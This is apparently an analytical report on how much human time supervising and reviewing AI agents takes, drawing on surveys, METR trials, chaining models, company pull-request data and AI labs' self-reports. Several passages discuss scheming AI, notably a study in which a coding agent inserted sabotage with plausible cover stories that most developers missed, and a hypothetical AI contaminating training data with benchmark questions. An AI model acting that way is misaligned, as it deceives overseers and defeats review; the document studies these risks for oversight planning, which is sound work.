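People disagree about whether supervising agents is tiring. Among technical users in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% said that agents increased their mental load and 51% said that agents reduced it. In a survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced more serious mental fatigue, and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that using more AI tools did not always go with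 higher productivity. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so they can't show how much time switching takes.

### Does checking get worse?

The researcher can easily raise her fan-out by reviewing less. Cutting the review share from 10% to 2% would raise the fan-out for four-hour subtasks from 1.4 to 2.1. Someone who runs many agents may therefore be well organised, or may not be reading much of what the agents produce.

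A developer who reads all the code her agents write will find it hard to keep several running. Long and colleagues cite figures of 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute for AI agents, compared with 20 to 40 lines for a person reading with focus. At those rates, reading every line would take her 3.5 to 10 times as long as the agent took to write it, so her fan-out would be 1.1 to 1.3 even if she did nothing else. The real number could be higher because agents also spend time on tests and other work that nobody has to read line by line.

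In practice, people often skim agents' work. Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which developers often skipped over long records of an agent's actions, some because there was too much to take in and others because they believed the agent was competent. One of their own interviewees read the agents' written summaries but not the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, is more reassuring. The experienced developers it studied planned carefully and gave agents only a few tasks at a time to keep control, though even they didn't always read the code.

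People who skim an agent's work can miss serious problems. Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which the coding agent inserted sabotage into the work, and 94% of the developers missed it. When a monitoring system gave an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The researchers attributed 67% of the failures to minimal code review, 22% to plausible cover stories from the agent, and 11% to excessive trust built up through routine use.

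Those percentages suggest that not looking was a bigger problem than being fooled, but the two causes are hard to separate because people who trust an agent have less reason to look. The figures also don't show whether the same developers would have done better with fewer agents or more time. The Boston Consulting Group survey linked mental fatigue from AI with more mistakes at work, but it can't establish that overload caused them. There is therefore stronger evidence that reviewers miss a great deal than that a heavier load makes them miss more.

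The sabotage result is worrying, whatever its cause, for anyone who keeps tasks short out of fear of scheming. An alignment researcher who suspects her AI of scheming might check its work more carefully than a developer who just wants working code. But if she approves 90 results without reading them properly, she spends time on 90 handoffs and gets little of the protection they were meant to provide.

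## How often must a person check, and does that change as projects grow?

The researcher could also let the AI finish several one-hour subtasks in a row and review only the end result, but more carefully. How long she can leave it alone depends on how quickly mistakes build up.

### How mistakes build up

Suppose each subtask succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the whole run. A run of *k* subtasks then succeeds with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 95% per subtask, four in a row succeed 81% of the time and five in a row 77%. A researcher who wants each run between checks to have at least an 80% chance of success therefore has to check after every fourth subtask. The table gives the maximum run length for more reliable AIs and the number of checks needed for the 90 one-hour subtasks in the sycophancy project.

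| Success rate per subtask | Chance that 100 in a row succeed | Longest run that stays above 80% | Checks over 90 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 23 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 | 1 |

The 80% threshold comes from Liang, who uses the same formula but writes that checkpoint frequency falls "only logarithmically with capability". In the table it falls much faster, because checks can be about ten times as far apart each time the error rate drops to a tenth. Liang is pessimistic because each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering effort. If so, each equal increase in effort multiplies the spacing by about ten. The effort required therefore grows only logarithmically with the spacing, which is good news for anyone who wants fewer checks.

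The AI can also catch some of its own mistakes, for example by running tests. If it fixes four out of five, a success rate of 95% rises to 99% and the longest run grows from 4 subtasks to 22. Four out of five is the rate Liang gives the strongest agent in the paper's simulations.

Real failures don't follow the formula exactly. If an AI were equally likely to fail at every moment, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). Kwa and colleagues found that it was a quarter to a sixth. Someone who used the formula to space her checks based on the 50% horizon would therefore check too rarely.

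### Does the human share shrink in bigger projects?

At any fixed success rate, a project twice as long needs twice as many checks. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang argues that all the other human work doubles too. The paper's model treats a project as a series of *E* small decisions and divides the human work into specification, verification (checking the results), correction (fixing errors) and decomposition (cutting the project into pieces the AI can handle).

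Specification depends on the *novelty fraction*, the share of decisions for which the AI can't predict what the person wants. In the sycophancy project, the AI can probably guess a sensible file format, but it didn't guess that some of the users in the dialogues should be annoyed. If ν is the novelty fraction and the other three parts cost *v*, *c* and *m* per decision, total human effort is:

H = (ν + v + c + m) × E

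The researcher's effort is then proportional to the size of the project. With one-hour subtasks, she spends 28 hours on a 100-hour project, so she would spend 280 hours on a similar 1,000-hour project. The speedup would stay at 3.1. A better AI would reduce the 28%, but the percentage would still be the same for large and small projects.

Liang also concludes that if the AI can handle the project alone, human effort is a small fixed amount, and otherwise it grows in step with the project. This conclusion depends on five assumptions, and Liang explains what would happen if each were false.

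| Assumption | How it could fail | What happens to human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction settles many later decisions | Specification shrinks, possibly by a lot, but Liang expects it to grow nearly as fast as the project |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | The AI guesses some decisions right part of the time | Effort per decision falls, but the total stays proportional |
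| Someone has to inspect the output | Automated tests or formal proofs do the checking | Verification can become a fixed cost |
| The person knows what she wants from the start | She finds out by seeing partial results | Effort is at least proportional |
| The AI doesn't learn during the project | It needs fewer instructions as it goes along | Specification could grow only with the logarithm of project size |

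The fourth assumption could also fail because an AI pursues goals of its own, a case Liang leaves out of the model.

The model assumes a fixed amount of effort per decision, so it doesn't show that effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang acknowledges this, calling the sum "essentially bookkeeping". In simulations of projects with 10 to 5,000 decisions, effort grew almost exactly in proportion, but this adds no evidence because anyone can get the same answers by hand. In one setup, 10% of decisions are novel and each takes one unit of effort to specify. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision. The AI gets 70% of novel decisions and 5% of routine ones wrong, which makes 0.115 errors per decision, and each error takes two units to fix. The total is 0.38 units per decision, and the simulation gave 0.377.

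The productivity studies Liang cites don't settle the question either. They mostly compare work with and without AI, or routine tasks with novel ones, and don't track how the time people spend changes as projects get bigger.

The first assumption looks the weakest. Redwood Research's short guidance for months of software work is what one would expect if a general instruction can settle many decisions. Liang argues only briefly that specification would still grow almost in proportion to the project, and says the prediction most likely to be wrong is that there is no middle ground. Liang considers learning during a project the most likely way around the bottleneck in the long run, though the paper says no current system does this.

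One better argument for proportional effort in research is that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Liang's example is asking an AI to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person may object if the app is legally doubtful or collapses after six months, though the instruction ruled out neither. Longer projects give people more chances to discover such preferences. In the sycophancy project, for example, the researcher discovered a preference for some annoyed users.

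The other argument is that better guessing by the AI can't reduce the effort of checking. In one of Liang's simulations, a person whose AI correctly infers 99% of what she wants still spends 0.06 units of effort per decision, 0.05 of it on checking. The checking effort falls only if tests can do the work or if she can safely look at less of the output.

### Adding people, and Brooks's law

A team could try to shorten a large project by adding people, each with their own AI agents. But adding people to a late software project makes it later, according to Brooks's law, which comes from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty.

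Liang extends this to teams with AI. If *n* people share a project, the elapsed time *T* is:

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term is the work itself, which gets shorter as more people share it. In this formula, *c* is all the human effort per decision. The second term is the time people spend staying in agreement, and it grows with the team. The third is the time they spend fitting everyone's output together. It grows with the team and also with τ, the speed at which each person produces work with AI, because faster colleagues produce more that has to fit. For a project of 5,000 decisions, Liang's numbers give these results:

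| Speed with AI | Best team size | Elapsed time | Team size × elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 times | 60 | 84 | 5,000 |
| 5 times | 32 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 10 times | 18 | 55 | 1,000 |

The strongest AI cuts total human time to a tenth, but elapsed time falls only from 100 units to 55. The best team size also falls from 100 people to 18. If all 100 stayed and used the strongest AI, the project would take 155 units, longer than without AI, because they would spend nearly all that time coordinating. Five people with the strongest AI would take 107.5 units, almost as fast as the best team of 100 without it.

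Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the model and didn't measure them in real teams. The result depends heavily on the third term, the extra time it takes to fit AI output together. Without it, the best team with the strongest AI would have 32 people, and elapsed time would fall to 32 instead of 55. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with agents' overlapping changes, which is some reason to think the extra time is real. But nobody has shown that it rises in step with AI speed, and good automated tests might keep it down.

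The model suggests that hiring is a poor way for an alignment team to make up for slow human checking once the AI is fast. A second researcher could take half of the 90 subtasks, but the two researchers would have to agree on what counts as a sycophantic answer and make sure their training data fit together.

### When one check covers several steps

Checking takes up so much time in these models partly because it grows with the amount of work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, ask what happens if it doesn't. They are economists and computer scientists studying how firms divide work between people and AI. Their model describes a job as a sequence of steps, each of which a firm can handle in one of three ways:

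- A person does the step by hand.
- AI does the step and a person checks the result. Demirer and colleagues call this *augmented*.
- AI does the step and passes the result straight to another AI step. They call this *automated*.

A *chain* is a run of AI steps with one check at the end. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore the time to instruct the AI and check the last step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

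In the paper's main example, a job has three steps. The paper gives no units, so call them minutes:

| Step | By hand | Instructing and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected human time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If we choose who does each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three in a chain, a person spends four minutes on each attempt. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, so the chain takes 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes of the person's time. Giving AI the second step saves time overall, even though a person does that step in about half the time, because stopping for a person there would break the chain.

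In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that a single step that is "super hard for the AI" can undermine an entire chain. In this example, though, the full chain beats handling the steps separately as long as the AI succeeds at step 2 more than about 13% of the time.

Most of the saving comes from skipping the check on step 1, which takes as long as doing the step by hand. Skipping it makes sense only if a four-minute look at the final result would reveal a mistake that takes 25 minutes to find at its source. Sometimes it would. For example, nobody needs to read every line of a program whose output is easy to verify. In the sycophancy project, a shortage of good arithmetic dialogues might show up as a lower arithmetic score. But if the AI copied benchmark questions into the training data, the final score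 would go up, and a researcher who looked only at the score would be more likely to approve the work.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, but they note that adding a step can still save time if the extra checking takes less time than handling that step separately. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but the amount of time saved still depends on how much a person can tell from the last result.

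### Why the order of steps matters

If one check can cover several neighbouring steps, it helps to have a job's AI-suited steps side by side rather than scattered. Demirer and colleagues show this with two hard steps and two easy ones. A hard step takes six minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes of human time per AI attempt, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. An easy step takes eight minutes by hand or six minutes of human time per AI attempt, and AI succeeds 70% of the time.

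AI isn't worth using on an easy step alone, because it takes an expected 8.6 minutes of human time, compared with 8 minutes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, a person should therefore do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the same steps are reordered so that the two easy ones are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain. This cuts the expected human time for those two steps from 16 minutes to 12.2, and the whole job then takes 24.2.

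Shahidi uses teaching as an example in Burnham's article. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI can do much of the preparation in one go. A tutor does similar work, but in small pieces between exchanges with a student.

A researcher can sometimes rearrange her own project in the same way. If she decides on the topics, the users' tone and the format before any data exists, the AI can write, clean and format all the dialogues without stopping. Making each decision only when it comes up would break the same work into pieces. But deciding early means choosing before she has seen any results, and some of her preferences may become clear only afterwards.

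### Evidence from real work

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI in the pattern their model predicts. They took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O\*NET, a database of work in the United States. They identified where people use AI from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to those tasks. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order.

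They tested three predictions, and the February 2026 version of the paper gives detailed results for each:

- **AI tasks should come in runs.** The average run was 1.45 tasks long. When Demirer and colleagues shuffled the order of tasks 1,000 times, the runs were almost always shorter.
- **AI neighbours should make AI use more likely.** If the task just before or after was one that people used AI for, the chance that they also used it for the task in between was about 12 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 4 or 5 points in comparisons of similar tasks in different occupations. Tasks two places away then made almost no difference.
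- **Scattered AI-suited tasks should lead to less AI use.** Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, those with more scattered tasks used AI for fewer of them. A rise of 0.1 in the paper's measure of scattering, which can't exceed 1, went with a drop of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI.

The third result was clear under a broad definition of suitable tasks, which covered 44% of tasks, but not under a strict one, which covered 14%.

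The order of the steps could be unreliable because a language model invented it, so the October 2026 version of the paper adds 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in an order that practitioners recorded. Demirer and colleagues report that AI steps cluster there too, and that scattered steps again go with less AI use. One weakness of these data is that AI use is inferred by matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task. Only 4% of steps were counted as done with AI.

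The results give reasonably good evidence that AI use clusters, but little evidence about unchecked chains. The conversations come from many users, and two neighbouring tasks count as a chain if people use Claude for both, even if a person reviews the first before starting the second. Neighbouring tasks may also involve similar kinds of work, which would produce clusters without any chaining. In the February version, Demirer and colleagues say they do not claim the relationships are causal. Chains were short even by their definition. The average length was 1.45, so at least 55% of chains consisted of a single task.

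### What checking every short task rules out

In the chaining model, AI works without supervision only inside a chain. If a person must check every step, automation in the paper's sense is impossible, and the person must either do each step by hand or check the AI's version of it. The three-step job then takes 35.4 minutes instead of 15.6. Grouping AI-suited steps together also gains nothing, and there is no reason to give AI a step that a person does better.

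A limit on task length is less strict than this. If all three steps fit into an hour of skilled work, the AI can do them as a single subtask. The limit matters when a useful chain is longer than the limit, or when a checkpoint falls in the middle of the chain.

Checking after every step also adds more human time as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with an easy step and a hard one, where the AI's success rate on the hard step is its rate on the easy step raised to the power 11. Until the AI succeeds at the easy step 50% of the time, it isn't worth using. From there to about 92%, it should do only the easy step, so checking after every step adds no time. Above 92%, it should do both steps in a chain, and each further improvement saves more time than before. At 95%, checking after every step raises the human time from 7.4 minutes to 10.2, and at 99%, from 4.5 to 7.9.

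How long the 100-hour project takes the researcher depends on how much she has to read. Suppose each one-hour subtask succeeds 95% of the time, and she restarts a run if it fails. Each attempt takes six minutes to hand off, plus three minutes of waiting per subtask. The table compares two kinds of review. In the first, she can find any mistake in the run by spending six minutes on the last result. In the second, she has to spend six minutes on every subtask. Both totals include the 10 hours of work she does herself.

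| Subtasks between checks | Hours if she reviews only the last result | Speedup | Hours if she reviews everything | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 4.5 | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 4.9 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 40.4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 33.8 | 3.0 | 74.3 | 1.3 |

If she only has to review the last result, checking about every six subtasks is best, and checking every subtask adds 13.5 hours. If she has to review everything, checking about every three is best, and checking every subtask adds only 4.5 hours. In both cases, very long runs between checks are a bad idea because she throws away too much work when they fail.

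A more reliable AI widens the gap between checking occasionally and reviewing everything. At 99% reliability per subtask, the project takes 16.6 hours if she checks only the last result of every 18 subtasks, a speedup of 6.0. If she has to review everything, it takes about 25.9 hours at best, a speedup of 3.9.

These totals assume that retrying works, as it does in the chaining model. METR's finding that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of tasks near its time horizon suggests that retrying often won't work. If a run contains a subtask the AI can't do, repeating the run only wastes time, while a check partway through would show her where the problem is.

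Checking every subtask adds little work for the researcher when she would have to read everything anyway, as with a conceptual analysis or data that could contain hidden errors. It adds much more when a quick test at the end would catch any mistake. If she is worried about scheming, that test has to catch deliberate sabotage as well as ordinary errors. The chaining model does not account for sabotage, because it assumes that failures are independent accidents and that the final check always reveals them.

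## What has been measured about human time in work with AI?

The numbers in the sycophancy project are invented, but researchers have measured some of the quantities they stand for. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where tasks often last a few hours and computers record every change. In the speedup formula, *c*/*L* is the human time spent on handoffs, *r* is the human time spent on review, and 1/*a* is the time spent waiting for the AI. Few studies measure these separately. Most measure only the overall speedup, or count how much people produce without timing the work.

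### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Early experiments found that AI tools made programmers faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task similar to their usual work. They estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But people working on a task set by experimenters don't have years of experience with the code, and that experience might make AI less useful.

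Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on people's own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In this METR trial, 16 developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

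In METR (2025), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, a speedup factor of 0.84. The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. METR considered this misjudgement a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

The developers also recorded their screens, which makes this one of the few studies to time parts of the work separately. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 74 tasks with good enough recordings. On the 44 tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, the closest activity in the trial to writing specifications. They spent a smaller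 share of their time writing code and looking things up than on the tasks that did not allow AI.

The formula compares review time with the time a task takes without AI. Since tasks took 19% longer with AI, the 9% review share becomes roughly 11%, close to the 10% assumed for the sycophancy project. The waiting share becomes roughly 5%, which matches the project's AI speed of 20. But the formula's costs are per hour of delegated work, and these developers did much of the work themselves. If they delegated half of it, the review share would be about 21%.

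Much of the AI's work also went to waste. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing every change and doing the task by hand. The break-even task length from earlier can include such failures. If the AI fails on a share *f* of subtasks and the developer redoes them by hand, it becomes:

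L = c / (1 − r − 1/a − f)

If delegating has the same time overhead as in the sycophancy project and fails 56% of the time, it saves time only on pieces of work longer than about 21 minutes, compared with 7 minutes when nothing fails. Many requests in the trial were probably smaller than that, because developers usually asked the AI for fairly short outputs. The calculation is rough because developers sometimes tried another prompt after rejecting a suggestion, but it shows how a tool that is often right can still slow people down.

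The developers' knowledge of their projects also made AI less useful. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and they complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that one line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. A researcher several weeks into her own project also has a lot of unwritten knowledge, and she must either include it in each specification or fix the mistakes that come from leaving it out.

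Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this familiarity, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. They warned against relying on any single cause, because the trial was too small to separate them, and against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later models. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest gains, so although they overestimated how much it would help overall, they had some idea of where it would help most.

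### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
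| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. More seriously, the trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he estimated would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If he was right, the trial left out tenfold speedups.

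Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none. METR thinks that these problems make its estimates too low and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they value it, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down, so METR's description seems fair.

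Parallel agents made time harder to measure. Developers had to report how long each task took, but many worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If they counted the wait, they were reporting elapsed time, and if they left it out, they were reporting human time. In the sycophancy project with an AI only four times as fast as the researcher, the speedup was 2.0 in elapsed time and 3.6 in human time, so a trial that mixes the two measures could produce almost any speedup in between.

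METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies of companies avoid this recruitment problem because nobody has to stop using AI. But people choose when to start using it, which makes it harder to tell what AI caused. In the most detailed example, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting.

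In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as use accumulated. Some other statistical methods gave smaller effects for adopting AI, and one result could easily have been due to chance. He and colleagues are therefore more confident that AI increased output than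 about the amount.

Developers were active on about one more day a month, 15.2 instead of 14.1, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Splitting changes into smaller pieces doesn't explain it either, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, where developers worked on large, mature projects.

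The number of reviewers did not keep up with the code:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

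These figures suggest that each person did a nearly fixed amount of careful review. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Comments are an imperfect sign of care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. But the simplest explanation is that people handled the extra code by checking less of it.

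In the formula, this appears as a smaller review share and so a larger speedup. The improvement is real only if the automated reviewers catch what people would have caught, or if the human reviewers weren't catching much anyway.

Delays grew less than the queue model would predict. In that model, if a reviewer is busy more than half the time, doubling the work makes the queue grow without limit. But at this company, AI-written pull requests took only about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The queue model assumes that reviewers spend as long on each request as before, whereas these reviewers could approve a change without comment. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, and without this the delay might have been more than 20%.

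Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These results are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out defects that take months to appear. They also provide very little evidence about sabotage, because a scheming AI would try to produce changes that nobody wants to undo.

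He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. It had unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and a strong push from management, so its gains are probably larger than most companies should expect.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, and He and colleagues didn't measure how much the added code accomplished. Suppose writing code is a third of the work on a release and AI makes it twice as fast. If testing, planning and coordination take as long as before, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.2 for the whole release. Measuring only the stage that AI speeds up most therefore exaggerates the project's speedup.

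### Disagreement about code review

Developers disagree about whether people should still review all this code. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used language models to help analyse a sample of 3,100. Some writers thought review had become the main bottleneck, while others thought AI could take it over. Others worried that developers would stop understanding their own code. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI depends mostly on the team, including its reviewers' expertise and how it organises their work.

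Online opinions are weak evidence about how people spend their time. The researchers acknowledge that early adopters and companies selling AI tools write a lot of this material, and that AI may have written some of it. The collected opinions are more useful as a list of possible causes to test.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined public pull requests on GitHub and found nearly the opposite of what happened at He and colleagues' company. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones, while human review at the company became less common over a similar period. Agents' pull requests on GitHub were also merged several times faster than people's, whereas AI-written changes at the company took longer. Part of the difference may come from how the comparisons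 were made, since He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author.

The results also depend on whether the developer who starts an agent counts as a reviewer of its work. On GitHub, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by that developer, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. People seem to check agents' work fairly often if this developer counts as a reviewer, but much of the work gets no independent check if she counts as the author. The researcher in the sycophancy project is also partly author and partly reviewer. She didn't write the training data, so she can review it without an author's preconceptions, but she wrote the specification and may miss mistakes that come from her own instructions.

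*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. It cites earlier research in which developers at large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and feedback often took more than 24 hours. If the number of reviews doubled and each took as long as before, these developers would spend 20% to 30% of their hours on review, and they might start approving changes without comment.

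Monperrus thinks people are also poorly suited to finding subtle mistakes in hundreds of lines of plausible AI code. They approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of security. He would have a separate AI agent review most changes and leave people to review those that are risky or unusual, or that the AI reviewer is unsure about.

The company's data support Monperrus's claim that human review gets thinner when there is too much code. They don't show that AI review is an adequate replacement, and he presents no new experiment to test this. He acknowledges that an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. That might be enough for ordinary bugs, but someone worried about scheming also has to ask whether the reviewing AI would report sabotage if it found it.

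### What AI companies report about themselves

The figures closest to AI research are self-reported by companies that build AI and have a commercial interest in showing that their products work. But these companies also know far more about their staff's work than outsiders do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published important caveats with their numbers.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI.

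Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, the fourfold gain they reported would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with different people and much better tools, but the correction gives a sense of how far off the poll could be.

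As its engineers produced more code, Anthropic found that human review had become "a new bottleneck", a problem it compares to Amdahl's law. It doesn't report how many hours people spend reviewing, so readers can't calculate what share of human time goes to review. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic ran this tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed those bugs.

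By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, partly because its method of attributing code has gaps. Engineers still direct and review the work, but the figure doesn't measure how much time this takes them. It could be a few minutes a day or most of the week.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total human time.

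This ratio is closer to a measure of fan-out than of speedup. In the sycophancy project with one-hour subtasks, the AI runs for 4.5 hours and the researcher works for 28, a ratio of 0.16, but the project finishes 3.1 times sooner. With the slower AI, the ratio rises to 0.8 while the speedup falls to 2.0. Running time also increases when agents work slowly, repeat failed attempts or do work that nobody needed. OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers keep far more agents busy than the researcher in the example could. The figures don't show whether this is because the agents need much less attention per hour of running time or because people check the results less closely.

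Over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The formula has no separate term for interventions because it assumes the researcher leaves the AI alone between the handoff and the review. The simplest way to include them is to add their time to the handoff time. If half of the four-hour subtasks in the sycophancy project needed a six-minute intervention, the total would rise from 25.8 hours to 26.9 and the speedup would fall from 3.9 to 3.7. Half-hour interventions would bring the total to 31.4 hours and the speedup to 3.2.

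OpenAI counted interventions but doesn't say how long they took. A quick answer to a question and an afternoon of debugging would count the same. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Uncertain outcomes are common in research, and they may take people the longest to review.

Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that the work people keep for themselves, *d* in the formula, has not disappeared. Very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning, and people still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so AI may not explain all of the increase.

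### The missing measurements

Software is easier to check than much alignment research, because a developer can often run a test to see whether new code works, while a researcher has no such test for whether she has interpreted an experiment correctly. The AI companies' figures don't measure the time researchers spend on such judgments. They are mostly counts of code, experiments and agent running time, and OpenAI's definition of "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

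The largest gap is the time it takes to write a specification. METR's first trial recorded how long developers spent on prompts, but typing a request into a code editor is different from deciding what 500 training dialogues should contain. If the handoff takes longer than the six minutes assumed for the sycophancy project, the speedup can drop sharply, especially with short subtasks:

| Handoff time per subtask | Speedup with one-hour subtasks | Speedup with four-hour subtasks |
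|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 6 minutes | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 15 minutes | 2.2 | 3.4 |
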